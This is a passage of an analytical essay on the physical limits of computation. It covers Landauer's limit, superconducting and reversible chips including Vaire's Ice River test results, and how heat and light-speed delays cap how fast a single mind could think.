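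Thermal radiation carries away 4/3 as much entropy per joule as heat conducted at the same temperature. Wright therefore finds that a radiating computer could do 4/3 as many operations as the formula above allows, using only ¾kT ln 2 of energy for each. In his derivation, the radiator starts out very cold and warms up as computing is added in small steps. The earliest heat leaves at a lower temperature than the last, so the operations that produced it needed less energy. The result does not violate the Landauer limit, because each step obeys the limit at its own temperature. A computer at one uniform temperature would not get the extra operations. Tkachenko, who obtains the same factor, calls the discrepancy "largely academic". The factor multiplies every rate by a constant and leaves the exponent of ¾ unchanged.

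Temperature alone therefore limits speed only weakly. An irreversible computer has to be warmer than its surroundings or have a refrigerator, but running 30 kelvins warmer takes only a tenth more energy per bit, and doubling its absolute temperature doubles the energy. Both increases are small compared with the million-fold gap between today's chips and the Landauer limit, so defending the speed claim would require a stronger reason.

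### Can superconductors make up for the refrigerator?

The argument so far compares computers that run at the same multiple of the Landauer limit. If cold electronics came much closer to the limit than warm electronics, they could save more energy than the refrigerator used. If the refrigerator uses C joules of work to remove each joule of heat, the cold electronics must be 1 + C times as efficient as the warm ones to break even. By Ambature's figures, that ratio is between 10 and 26 at 77 K, depending mostly on the refrigerator.

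Ordinary silicon comes nowhere near that. He, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Cryo-CMOS Technology*, adjusted a silicon process for use at 77 K. Their test circuits ran 20 per cent faster, and a computing system used 37 per cent less power. Even with an ideal refrigerator, though, such a system would use 2.4 times as much energy as a warm one. *SupeRBNN* (2023), a design for a superconducting neural network, puts the gain from cooling silicon at about 1.5 times and the refrigerator's consumption at 9.65 times the chip's own, so the cold chip would use about seven times as much energy overall. According to ServerNews' *AirTrunk и Emergence Quantum изучат криогенное охлаждение в ЦОД* (2026), the data-centre operator AirTrunk and its partner Emergence Quantum have agreed to study cryogenic cooling for data centres, which they expect to make silicon chips faster and more efficient. The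 extra speed is plausible, but on these figures the refrigerator would use more energy than the chips saved.

Superconductors are a more serious case. Below a critical temperature they have no electrical resistance, so wires made from them lose almost no energy, and wires account for much of the energy an ordinary chip uses. The switch in a superconducting circuit is a Josephson junction, two superconductors with a thin layer of another material between them. When the current through it passes a threshold, the junction produces a pulse of voltage. *The need for sustainable hardware*, from the Belgian chip research institute imec, gives the pulse's energy as 2 × 10^-20 joules and its duration as about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. The energy is this small partly because the voltage is low. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (Kundu, Bhattacharjee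 and colleagues, 2024) lists about a millivolt for these circuits and 0.7 volts for silicon. According to the same paper, the energy per switch depends on thermal noise, whereas in silicon it depends on how small the manufacturer can make the device. At 4 K, where these circuits work, thermal noise is 75 times weaker than in a warm room.

Refrigeration offsets much of this. imec expects a system that uses one kilowatt at 4 K to need the equivalent of 500 kilowatts at room temperature, and the next table applies that ratio to every cold device. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting device that flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy physics allows. The table uses this device for its memory bit and takes the minimum to be the Landauer limit at 4 K.

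| Device | Energy at the device | Energy with refrigerator | Multiple of the Landauer limit at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon logic gate, warm | 10^-16 to 10^-13 J | the same | 35 thousand to 35 million |
| Josephson junction, 4 K | 2 × 10^-20 J | 10^-17 J | 3,500 |
| Superconducting memory bit, 4 K | 2 × 10^-22 J | 10^-19 J | 35 |
| Perfect bit, 4 K | 4 × 10^-23 J | 2 × 10^-20 J | 7 |

The objection is right that a junction, even with the refrigerator, uses a tenth of the energy of the most efficient silicon gate. Amir reports a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips for the memory bit, which a refrigerator like imec's would reduce to about 2,000. That is still a large advantage, but it is for a single memory bit, not a complete computer.

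Complete systems show smaller gains, and most of the evidence for them comes from projections. imec's unbuilt design, a stack of 100 boards, would use 500 kilowatts to perform 2 × 10^19 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is 4 × 10^13 operations per joule, 25 times as many as NVIDIA's 2026 site. If Ho and colleagues are right, silicon may still improve 200-fold. imec also finds that small superconducting systems use more power than silicon ones, and that the advantage appears only at tens to hundreds of petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is 10^15 FLOP per second), where the overhead of cooling is lower. Kundu and colleagues simulated the training of three language models on 64 superconducting processors and found it 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as on 64 of NVIDIA's H100s, mostly because data moved faster. This result supports a claim about speed, but they left a detailed account of power use for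 later work.

Researchers have built some superconducting processors, including MANA. In IEEE Spectrum's *New superconductor microprocessor yields a substantial boost in efficiency*, Christopher Ayala, one of MANA's designers, says its kind of logic is about 80 times as energy-efficient as advanced silicon transistors, including cooling. In *SupeRBNN*'s device simulations, the same kind of logic is two to three orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than silicon at 77 K, again including cooling. Both figures compare individual devices, and they somewhat overstate the technology's advantage because these circuits save energy by switching gradually and are most efficient at low clock speeds.

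The energy needed for cooling can cancel out a superconducting chip's advantage over silicon. *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) presents SPINIC, a superconducting chip that imitates networks of neurons. Excluding the energy used for cooling, SPINIC performs 93,000 billion synaptic operations per joule, against 649 billion for Tianjic, a silicon chip from 2020. Including it, SPINIC performs 311 billion and Tianjic 474 billion. The paper describes its allowance for refrigeration, a factor of 300, as deliberately exaggerated, but imec's own figure is 500. A more efficient type of superconducting circuit would raise SPINIC to a projected 9,000 billion with cooling included, 19 times Tianjic's figure.

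Even when a computer's electronics are cooled, the parts that stay warm can use most of its power. Ambature cites a 2013 estimate that a large superconducting supercomputer would use about two megawatts. Its cold electronics would use less than a kilowatt and their refrigerator 343 kilowatts. Power supplies, storage and connections at room temperature would use the other 1,600 kilowatts.

Ambature proposes using superconductors that work at 77 K, where refrigeration takes far less energy. The memo estimates that they would be 12 to 40 times as efficient as superconductors at 4 K, even with its least efficient refrigerator, and it acknowledges the company's interest in the answer. But the estimate assumes that a junction uses no more energy at 77 K than at 4 K. If the energy has to stay well above thermal noise, as Kundu and colleagues describe, a junction at 77 K needs about 19 times as much,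 which would cancel most or all of the advantage.

So superconducting electronics may well use less energy than today's silicon, even counting the refrigerator, at least in large installations. Their advantage would come from wasting less energy per switch relative to the Landauer limit, and cooling them would still take extra energy. A Josephson junction uses about 520 times the Landauer limit at 4 K. A room-temperature switch that also used 520 times its own limit would need 1.5 × 10^-18 joules, about a seventh of what the junction needs with its refrigerator. Nobody knows how to build such a switch, and until someone does, the most efficient computer on Earth could be a very cold one.

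## How much speed must be given up to compute with less energy?

A reversible computer avoids the Landauer limit as long as it erases nothing, and physicists have known since 1973 that such a computer is possible. But under Hanson's rule for logic gates, it saves energy only by running slowly. Both the speed claim and the sufficiency claim depend on how much speed it gives up and how many extra devices it needs to compensate.

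### Computing without erasing

An AND gate has two inputs and one output, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, any of three pairs of inputs could have produced it, so the gate has discarded information. Bennett and Landauer (1985), in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*, describe the Fredkin gate, invented by Edward Fredkin, which discards no information. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first input passes through unchanged. If it is 0, the other two do too, and if it is 1, they swap places. Anyone who knows the outputs can therefore work out the inputs.

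A designer can make the gate act as an AND gate by feeding A into the first input, B into the second and a constant 0 into the third. The third output is then 1 only if A and B are both 1. The other two outputs are by-products called garbage bits. Fredkin gates can perform any logic a computer needs, but they leave garbage at every step. Landauer had expected such garbage to fill the memory, and according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), he gave up on reversible computing for that reason.

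Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to clear a calculation's intermediate results without erasing them. The computer runs the calculation forwards and keeps them all. It copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing because the blank memory was in a known state. Then it runs the whole calculation backwards, so that each gate turns its outputs back into its inputs. At the end the memory holds the original input and the answer, and the scratch space is blank again.

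A calculation of T steps takes 2T steps this way and needs extra memory roughly proportional to T. In his slides, Bennett compares the intermediate results to stepping stones that a traveller lays to cross a river and then picks up again. The traveller must stand on one stone to lay or lift the next. A traveller willing to take longer can cross with fewer stones by going back to collect some of them on the way. Suppose a calculation has 1,024 segments, each ending in one stored result.

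| Method | Segments run, forwards or backwards | Results stored at once |
|---|---|---|
| Clear everything at the end | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| Clear in blocks of 32 | 3,969 | 63 |
| Clear in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on | 59,049 | 11 |

The middle method takes about twice as long as the first and needs a sixteenth of the memory. In *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, Grochow and Wolpert list nearly twenty later papers on such trade-offs. Reversible computing is thus slower than ordinary computing even without friction, but only modestly slower for most purposes.

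### Why slow switching wastes less

A computer that erases nothing still produces heat if its parts move against friction or its currents flow through resistance. A chip typically stores a 1 as charge on a tiny capacitor, with capacitance C and voltage V. An ordinary gate charges the capacitor by connecting it to the full supply voltage at once, and ½CV² of energy turns into heat as the charge flows, however low the resistance. The capacitor stores another ½CV², which becomes heat when the gate resets it to 0.

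An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually, over a time t. The current is then CV/t. In a wire of resistance R, the heat produced during the whole rise is

E = R × (CV/t)² × t = CV² × RC/t

Doubling t halves the heat. If the voltage takes 200 times RC to rise, the loss is a hundredth of ½CV². A device that takes longer over each operation completes fewer operations per second, so the loss per operation is proportional to the device's speed:

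E = bf

Here f is the number of operations each device performs per second, and b, in joule-seconds, measures how much friction or resistance the device has.

Bennett and Landauer derive the same law for a mechanical computer in which balls roll through pipes full of thick fluid. The drag on each ball is proportional to its speed, so pushing the balls half as fast over the same distance takes half the energy. The energy has no minimum if the computer can run arbitrarily slowly.

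Their other example is RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes. Random thermal motion pushes it backwards almost as often as forwards, and a slight chemical imbalance keeps it moving the right way. It loses kT ln r of energy per net step forward, where r is the ratio of forward steps to backward ones. If it takes 105 steps forward for every 100 back, it loses 7 per cent of the Landauer limit per net step, but takes 205 steps to advance by 5. Near balance, halving the excess of forward steps roughly halves both the energy lost per net step and the speed.

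An adiabatic chip also needs reversible logic to recover the charge. The supply can draw charge back gradually only along a conducting path from the capacitor. According to *RENESIS* (2026), a design tool for reversible circuits, this path exists only if the circuit has first undone the computation that put the charge there. If the circuit discards a bit instead, it loses the whole switching energy, which is far more than the Landauer limit. Recovering this larger amount is the main benefit of reversible logic for real chips.

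For example, a hypothetical device that loses 10^-16 joules per operation at one gigahertz, or a billion operations per second, has a b of 10^-25 joule-seconds. At one megahertz it loses 10^-19 joules per operation. Below 29 kilohertz it loses less than the Landauer limit per operation, which is possible in principle as long as it erases no information.

### More machines or more power

A device that performs f operations per second and loses bf joules on each uses bf² watts. For N devices, the total power is

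P = Nbf²

so each device can run at a speed of f = √(P/(Nb)), and all of them together achieve

throughput = Nf = √(NP/b)

If the power stays fixed and the number of devices rises a hundredfold, throughput rises tenfold. Each device runs at a tenth of its former speed and uses a tenth of the energy per operation. If the number of devices stays fixed, doubling their speed doubles the throughput but quadruples the power.

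For irreversible computers working at a fixed efficiency, throughput depends only on power, and extra chips are useless without extra electricity. For reversible ones, squaring the formula gives

N × P = b × throughput²

For a given throughput, the number of devices multiplied by their total power is constant. A civilisation can halve its energy use by doubling its devices, but it can't minimise both.

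Three times humanity's combined brainpower is 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP per second, at the median estimate of 10^18 FLOP per second for each brain. The table gives the quantities for this much computing, based on the hypothetical device and the assumptions that each FLOP takes 1,000 device operations and a chip holds 10^11 devices.

| Speed of each device | Number of devices | Chips per living person | Power | Share of intercepted sunlight |
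|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GHz | 2.4 × 10^22 | 30 | 2.4 × 10^15 W | 1.4% |
| 10 MHz | 2.4 × 10^24 | 3,000 | 2.4 × 10^13 W | 0.014% |
| 100 kHz | 2.4 × 10^26 | 300,000 | 2.4 × 10^11 W | 0.00014% |

The machines in the last row need a little over four times the power that the world's data centres used in 2025, but 10,000 times as many chips as those in the first row. So anyone who uses reversible computers to defend the sufficiency claim has to give both the share of sunlight and the share of mass that the same machine would need.

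Saving energy also slows down each mind. If a chain of reasoning must run one step at a time, a mind in the last row takes 10,000 times as long to complete it as a mind in the first. It might still be quick by human standards. In the brain-sized network that Tkachenko considered, each neuron switches about ten times a second, and a 100-kilohertz device completes 10,000 operations between switches. Slow devices are little problem when many machines can share the work, which is why Quanta Magazine describes AI, much of which runs in parallel, as the most promising use for reversible chips.

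Better engineering can reduce b, but it probably can't remove the trade-off. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, considers a computer with surface area A and volume V. Power can enter and heat can leave only through the surface, so the available power grows with A, while the number of devices grows with V. Putting these into the formula gives a throughput proportional to √(AV). Earley shows that this is an upper bound for both classical and quantum computers, and that irreversible ones achieve only a throughput proportional to A. Making a spherical computer ten times as wide therefore multiplies its throughput by up to 316 if it is reversible and by 100 if it isn't.

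This tradeoff is the strongest physical basis for the speed claim so far, though it makes faster computing use more energy without setting a maximum speed. Machines with plenty of power can run fast and accept the energy losses, while those short of power can build more of themselves.

### Losses that remain at low speed

A transistor lets a little current through even when it is off. This leakage continues for as long as an operation lasts, so slow operations lose more to it. If each device leaks L watts, the loss per operation becomes

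E = bf + L/f

which is smallest, at 2√(bL), when f = √(L/b). The hypothetical device, if it leaked 10^-13 watts, would do best at one megahertz. It would then lose 2 × 10^-19 joules per operation, 500 times less than at a gigahertz. Running it more slowly would waste energy.

The energy used to manufacture a device, averaged over its working life, adds to L just as leakage does. Once devices run at their best speed, a civilisation that wants more computing has to increase devices and power in the same proportion. The square-root law then no longer applies, and throughput is proportional to power, as it is for ordinary chips, but at a higher efficiency.

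How much energy this can save depends on the transistors. Michael Frank, who has worked on reversible chips since the 1990s, wrote in a forum comment as mikepfrank that the greatest possible saving is about the square root of the ratio of a device's on current to its off current. A ratio of a million would therefore allow roughly a thousandfold saving. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) modelled adiabatic versions of ordinary logic gates and found about a tenfold saving with a pessimistic model of leaky transistors. They predicted a saving of up to 10,000-fold with low-leakage transistors then in development.

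Correcting errors also takes a minimum amount of energy. Fredkin and his colleague Tommaso Toffoli imagined a computer made of frictionless billiard balls, which would lose no energy at any speed. Bennett and Landauer point out that the thermal motion of the molecules in the balls would send the balls off course after a few dozen collisions. A device that nudged each ball back into line would destroy the record of how far it had strayed, and destroying information releases heat. The heat can be small if errors are rare. A bit that is wrong one time in a million has an entropy of about 2 × 10^-5 bits, so correcting it after each operation releases at least that fraction of the Landauer limit as heat.

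A reversible computer also can't erase all of its memory without producing heat. It can clear its scratch work by running backwards, because it can reconstruct that work from the input. But Bennett notes that only an irreversible process can clear a tape of random data, which can't be reconstructed this way. The same applies to any old memory that the computer can't recreate from something else it holds. Keeping that memory avoids the heat but requires matter to store it.

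New data causes the same problem, because a machine with finite memory must eventually erase something to store it. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, names error correction and perception as the limits on reversible computing. In principle, neither needs much energy. A machine that took in 10^15 bits every second and later erased them all would need at least three millionths of a watt. If its gates lost 10^-16 joules for each erased bit, it would need a tenth of a watt. These losses rule out computing with no energy at all, but a planet of machines could still do a great deal of computing.

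### What the test chips have shown

Hardware is still far from these limits. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips from ordinary silicon transistors. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell. He says the field may be in an "infinite loop", in which new funders keep paying for the same milestone.

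He attributes much of the problem to the power supply. An adiabatic chip needs somewhere to store the energy it recovers until the next operation. A resonator stores it by passing it back and forth between a capacitor and an inductor, which is usually a coil of wire. A reversible chip moves about as much energy through its circuits as the ordinary chip it replaces, and saves only what the resonator returns. At a billion cycles a second, inductors small enough to fit on a chip lose too much of that energy.

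DeBenedictis, who runs a company called Zettaflops, proposes superconducting inductors that store more energy in less space. He estimates that one layer of them, covering the area of a Horse Ridge chip, which controls quantum computers, could handle 425 milliwatts. That is more than the chip's maximum of 165 milliwatts at 4 kelvin. An AI processor such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers. These figures are calculations, and nobody has built the devices. The inductors would also have to stay cold, and the energy used to refrigerate them would reduce the saving.

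The most prominent attempt to leave the loop is Ice River, a test chip from Vaire Computing. Earley co-founded the London company, and Frank now works there. In Vaire's August 2025 test, Ice River used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip resonator.

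Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in the trade publication EE Times, gives more detailed results. It uses the energy recovery factor, which Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines as the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy that turns into heat. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1, and the fraction of energy saved is 1 minus 1 over the factor. At 500 megahertz, Ice River achieved 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder (a circuit that adds numbers), which are savings of 44 and 29 per cent. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, or a saving of 50 per cent.

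The adder's result, which matches the 30 per cent in Science News, is more informative than the capacitor bank's, because the capacitors don't compute anything. But all these figures come from Vaire. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune in May that the company expected to halve the electricity needed for many computations, and that nobody had independently verified its early results. No independent measurement seems to have appeared since. The figures also compare Vaire's resonator only with a conventional supply driving the same kind of circuit, in an old manufacturing process labelled 22 nanometres, so they don't show that the chip would beat a modern AI processor.

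Outside engineers have mixed opinions. In Science News, DeBenedictis says Vaire has come closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. He notes that adiabatic chips are slow and that adding more of them to compensate raises the cost. Vaire concedes that its chips need slightly more silicon and have a lower top speed.

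Earley told eeNews Europe that the team deliberately kept the logic on the first chip simple and unoptimised, and that a second chip would aim to compete on power, performance and area. The articles Vaire listed on its website up to September 2026 include no results from the second chip. FirstPrinciples reports that the company plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and quotes theoretical estimates of a 4,000-fold gain in efficiency. A 30 per cent saving makes a chip only 1.4 times as efficient, so nearly all of that gain is still theoretical.

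### Will it matter before advanced AI?

Cannell concedes that reversible computers could eventually outdo conventional ones, but doubts that they will do so in time to affect the arrival of advanced AI. He argues that they use chip area much less efficiently and would restrict how programmers write software far more than the move from serial to parallel machines did. He has offered to bet that reversible computing won't become a multi-billion-dollar industry before artificial general intelligence arrives.

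His point about area follows from the throughput formula, and Vaire's concession supports it. His point about programming looks weaker. Vaire plans to build the reversible steps into the chip and keep its external connections conventional, so that existing software would run unchanged. *RENESIS* automatically converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones. It also compares the energy recovered with the extra wiring, garbage bits and backward steps required, so a designer can see when the conversion isn't worthwhile.

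Earley also disputes that speed must be lost. According to Fanatical Futurist (2025), she argues that chips already switch more slowly than their transistors could, to avoid overheating. A designer could save energy without losing speed by keeping the same switching time and changing only the shape of the voltage pulse. That is plausible for the first part of the saving, but the law E = bf still applies to the rest. Once the voltage rises as gradually as the cycle allows, only a longer cycle or a better device can reduce the energy loss further.

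The case for reversible computing depends mostly on a lack of alternatives. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories, where Frank once led a research group, predicted around 2019 that it would soon be the only way forward for general digital computing, and described the remaining challenges as difficult but not insurmountable. Ho and colleagues estimate that ordinary chips could still become 200 times more efficient, which suggests that "soon" was optimistic. Chip makers who can still improve their existing designs that much have little reason to replace them to save 30 per cent.

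Cannell would probably win his bet, because AI systems already do part of their developers' research, while the leading reversible chip is a demonstration containing an adder. But the bet is about which chips will run the first advanced AI, and a runaway Singularity would not have to keep using them. Machines that could design their own hardware would have a reason to return to Bennett's reversible computing as soon as electricity became scarcer than silicon.

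## How fast could one mind think before heat and the speed of light limit it?

Adding processors increases throughput, but it doesn't speed up a mind whose steps each depend on the result of the one before. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, describes this difference in terms of the critical path, the longest chain of such steps in a calculation. One processor needs 1,023 successive additions to sum 1,024 numbers, but 512 processors can do it in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Calculating how three bodies move under each other's gravity can't be divided up this way, because every position depends on the previous one.

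Most tasks combine work that can be split among processors with work that has to run in sequence. By Amdahl's law, if a twentieth of a task has to run in sequence, no number of processors can finish it more than 20 times faster than one processor could. Beyond that point, a mind can think faster only by finding a shorter chain of steps or taking less time over each one. Better programs could shorten the chain, but it is hard to predict by how much. The time each step takes depends on physics.

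### The heat of a million-fold speed-up

Suppose engineers build a machine the size of a brain that runs on a brain's 20 watts, and then speed it up a million times. It would live through a year in 32 seconds. If each operation still takes the same energy, the machine needs 20 megawatts. A brain's 1.3 litres would make a sphere with a radius of 6.8 centimetres and a surface of 0.058 square metres, so the heat flowing through each square metre is

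20 × 10^6 W / 0.058 m² ≈ 3.5 × 10^8 W/m²

The Sun's surface, at about 5,770 K, radiates σT^4, or 6.3 × 10^7 watts per square metre. The machine would have to shed more than five times as much per square metre. To do that by radiation alone, its surface would need to be about 8,800 K, which is too hot for any solid.

A million such machines running at ordinary speed would together use the same 20 megawatts and do the same amount of thinking. But they would have a combined surface of 58,000 square metres, so each square metre would shed only 350 watts, and heat would not be the problem it is for one fast mind.

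Water cools far better than radiation does. A surface 30 kelvins warmer than the water pumped past it sheds about 300 kilowatts of heat per square metre, which would let the sphere use 17 kilowatts and run about 860 times as fast as a brain. Running a million times as fast would require better efficiency, more surface area, or coolant inside the machine.

Efficiency would have to improve about 1,200-fold. If the brain is within a factor of seven of the Landauer limit, as Sandberg's detailed model of a neuron implies, an irreversible machine of this size and temperature could run no more than about 6,000 times as fast as a brain. His simple model leaves ample room for improvement. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that if the brain is near the practical limits, a machine that matched it would have little room left to improve through an intelligence explosion. A reader doubted this and instead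 started by assuming algorithms as capable as the brain's.

Reversible logic helps less with the speed of a single mind than with throughput, because the energy per operation rises in proportion to speed (E = bf). The same devices running a million times faster therefore use 10^12 times the power.

A larger machine has more surface through which to shed heat. If it still drew 20 megawatts, a water-cooled sphere 4.6 metres across would be large enough. But its parts would be 34 times as far apart, and the longer wires would use more energy. If wires used all the energy, widening the machine would raise its power as well as its surface area, and the heat per square metre would fall to 300 kilowatts only at a width of 157 metres, when the machine would draw 23 gigawatts. Sending signals by light would avoid most of this increase in power, and a machine several metres wide has room for the optical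 parts that Cannell considers too bulky for a brain.

The other remedy is to pump coolant through the machine. A litre of water that warms by 50 kelvins carries off about 210 kilojoules, so removing 20 megawatts would take 96 litres a second, in a machine with a total volume of 1.3 litres. If channels took up half of the machine's cross-section, the water would have to move at about 13 metres per second. Pumping it that fast would be difficult but thermodynamically possible. Sandberg points out that a bare sphere is the worst possible shape for losing heat, and that a sensible design would pump coolant through the core and out to large radiators. For a computer the size of a planet, he suggests a ring of radiator sails in orbit, with pipes running down to the ground.

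### Why more power per kilogram can mean less computing

Sandberg works out the general case in *Energy requirements of the singularity*. He starts from an idea of the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who has argued that complexity goes with the power that a system uses per kilogram. Call this Φ (phi), and suppose that it keeps rising exponentially. A ball of radius R and density ρ (rho) then produces heat throughout its volume and loses it only through its surface:

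heat produced = Φ × ρ × (4/3)πR^3

heat radiated = 4πR^2 × σT^4

The ball stays at or below a temperature T only if the first is no larger than the second, which gives

R < 3σT^4/(ρΦ)

If coolant instead carries X watts through each square metre of surface, the limit is R < 3X/(ρΦ). The next table applies both formulas to machines with the brain's energy per operation and the density of water, taking X as 300 kilowatts.

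| Speed compared with a brain | Power per kilogram | Largest radius, radiating at 300 K | Largest radius, radiating at 600 K | Largest radius, water-cooled surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 15 W | 9 cm | 1.4 m | 59 m |
| 1,000 times | 15 kW | 0.09 mm | 1.4 mm | 5.9 cm |
| 1,000,000 times | 15 MW | 0.00009 mm | 0.0014 mm | 0.06 mm |

A machine with a brain's size and power consumption could just about cool itself by radiating heat at room temperature. A spherical machine running a million times as fast would have to be smaller than a bacterium to cool itself this way.

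To find how much computing such a ball can do, Sandberg divides its power by the Landauer limit. With R at its maximum, the number of bits it can erase per second is

rate = 36πσ^3T^11/(k ln 2 × ρ^2Φ^2)

so the rate is proportional to T^11/Φ^2. Doubling the power per kilogram makes each kilogram compute twice as fast, but it halves the largest radius and so leaves an eighth of the volume. Twice the speed in an eighth of the matter is a quarter of the computing. Past the point where heat sets the size, each further increase in Φ makes a faster machine that gets less done. Cooling the surface with coolant removes the steep dependence on temperature, but the rate still falls as 1/Φ^2.

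Because the ball's computing speed rises with the eleventh power of its temperature, a hotter ball can compute much faster, though less efficiently. Doubling the temperature lets the ball be 16 times as wide, with 4,096 times the volume and power use. Each bit takes twice the energy to erase, so the ball computes 2,048 times as fast, which is half as much computation per unit of energy. Sandberg calls this a massive advantage for "extremely hot and dense computation", but his formula shows an advantage only for heat, not for density, because ρ^2 is in the denominator along with Φ^2. Heat also damages the machine, and in his 1999 paper he puts the limit for molecular matter at about 1,000 K, or 600 K if some parts are fragile.

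The same paper gives the example of a block of molecular circuits that stores 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre and erases each of them 10^15 times a second. Even at the Landauer limit, the block would release 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise. By Sandberg's formula, the largest ball of this material that could stay at 1,000 K by radiating its heat away would be 120 nanometres across. That is too small to hold even one bit, which at that density takes up a cube 1,000 nanometres wide.

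The formulas apply to a single compact machine, so they don't limit what many separate balls could do if they were far enough apart to cool. The reason to keep a machine compact is that signals between its parts can't travel faster than light.

### How far apart can the parts of one mind be?

Light covers 300,000 kilometres in a second. For a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, it covers 300 metres in each second the mind experiences. For a mind a billion times faster than a person, it covers 30 centimetres.

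| Distance | Time for light to cross it | As experienced at a million times human speed | At a billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 centimetres | 1 nanosecond | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| 300 metres | 1 microsecond | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Halfway round the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 19 hours | 2 years |
| To the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days | 41 years |

Real connections are slower because light in an optical fibre travels at about 70 per cent of its speed in a vacuum. Delays like these might give fast civilisations a reason to turn inward. They also limit how large a single mind can be.

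Sandberg measures the restriction by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time the system takes over one basic step. In a brain, signals travel about 0.1 metres at 100 metres per second, and a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire and recover, so the ratio is about 1. A brain-sized machine running a million times faster would take a nanosecond per step. If its signals moved at the speed of light, its ratio would be only 0.3, lower than a brain's, because light is three million times faster than a nerve signal. At a billion times human speed, the ratio would be about 300, and the machine's parts would spend most of their time waiting for signals from each other. To bring the ratio back to 1, the machine would have to shrink to 0.3 millimetres.

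That standard may be too strict. Sandberg notes that the human mind acts as a whole only over hundreds of milliseconds. A human-like mind that ran at normal speed and sent its signals by light could therefore be up to 30,000 kilometres wide before delays slowed it down. The maximum width falls to 30 metres at a million times normal speed and 3 centimetres at a billion times.

He also thinks larger minds could be possible if they were organised in layers. People react faster than their whole brains can because low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems step in only when necessary. A larger mind could have more layers, each slower than the one below. Its reflexes would be fast everywhere, but any thought that used the whole mind would still have to wait for signals to cross it.

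### Where the two limits meet

A faster mind has to be smaller, and a smaller one has less surface to lose heat through. Suppose the mind runs s times as fast as a person, at the brain's energy per operation, so that its power is 20s watts. If L is the greatest width that delays allow at human speed, the width at the higher speed is L/s and the surface is π(L/s)^2. The heat through each square metre is then

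heat flow = 20s^3/(πL^2)

Thinking ten times faster produces a thousand times as much heat per square metre. The maximum speeds below assume a surface that sheds 300 kilowatts per square metre.

| Energy per operation | Speed limit if the whole mind acts within a tenth of a second (L = 30,000 km) | Speed limit if a signal crosses in one neural step (L = 300 km) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the brain | 3.5 million times human speed | 160,000 times |
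| A thousandth of the brain's | 35 million times | 1.6 million times |
| A millionth of the brain's | 350 million times | 16 million times |

At 3.5 million times human speed, the machine would be 8.6 metres wide and use 70 megawatts, about as much as a large data centre. These are rough figures based on the assumptions that a human-like mind needs no more operations than a brain performs and that optical connections keep wider machines from using more energy.

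The maximum speed rises only with the cube root of efficiency or cooling. Computing a thousand times more efficiently allows only ten times the speed, and coolant channels that removed ten times as much heat would allow about twice the speed. To reach a billion times human speed, the machine would have to be more than 20 million times as efficient as the brain on the looser standard, and more than 200 billion times on the stricter one. If the brain is within a factor of seven of the Landauer limit, neither efficiency is possible without reversible computing.

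The speed claim has some truth for a single mind, because thermodynamic efficiency and the speed of light together limit how fast it can think. But that limit is hundreds of thousands or millions of times human speed, and it doesn't determine how many such minds there could be. The speed of switches may well impose a lower limit. Above about 10^15 transitions a second, the energy involved exceeds the strength of chemical bonds and ordinary matter breaks up. Sandberg puts the computers of 2018 about five orders of magnitude below that, at around 10^10 transitions a second. At that rate, a million-fold speed-up would allow only ten transitions for each step that takes a neuron a millisecond.

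### Why the quantum limits hardly matter

Physics also limits speed in a way that has nothing to do with heat. A quantum system needs energy to change from one state into another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the change takes at least

t = h/4E

where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. A system flipping back and forth between two states can reach this rate. One that passes through a long series of different states can go only half as fast, so each extra joule allows at most 3 × 10^33 more operations per second. The joule is not used up. The limit depends on how much energy the machine contains while it computes, whereas the Landauer limit is about how much it must release.

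In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied the two-state rate to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" with a volume of one litre. If all of its mass-energy, mc², went into computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The total is the same whether the energy goes into a few fast gates or many slow ones. At full memory, the laptop would be highly parallel, because one bit could flip ten billion times in the time light took to cross it.

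No laptop comes near this limit. Nearly all of a laptop's energy is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing, and the machine uses billions of electrons to represent one bit. Small quantum computers do reach the limit, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), but only if E counts just the energy of the interactions that operate their gates. To compute with the energy in its mass, Lloyd's laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvins. Even if fewer than one in ten billion operations went wrong, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd concludes that such a machine would have to run more slowly than physics otherwise permits.

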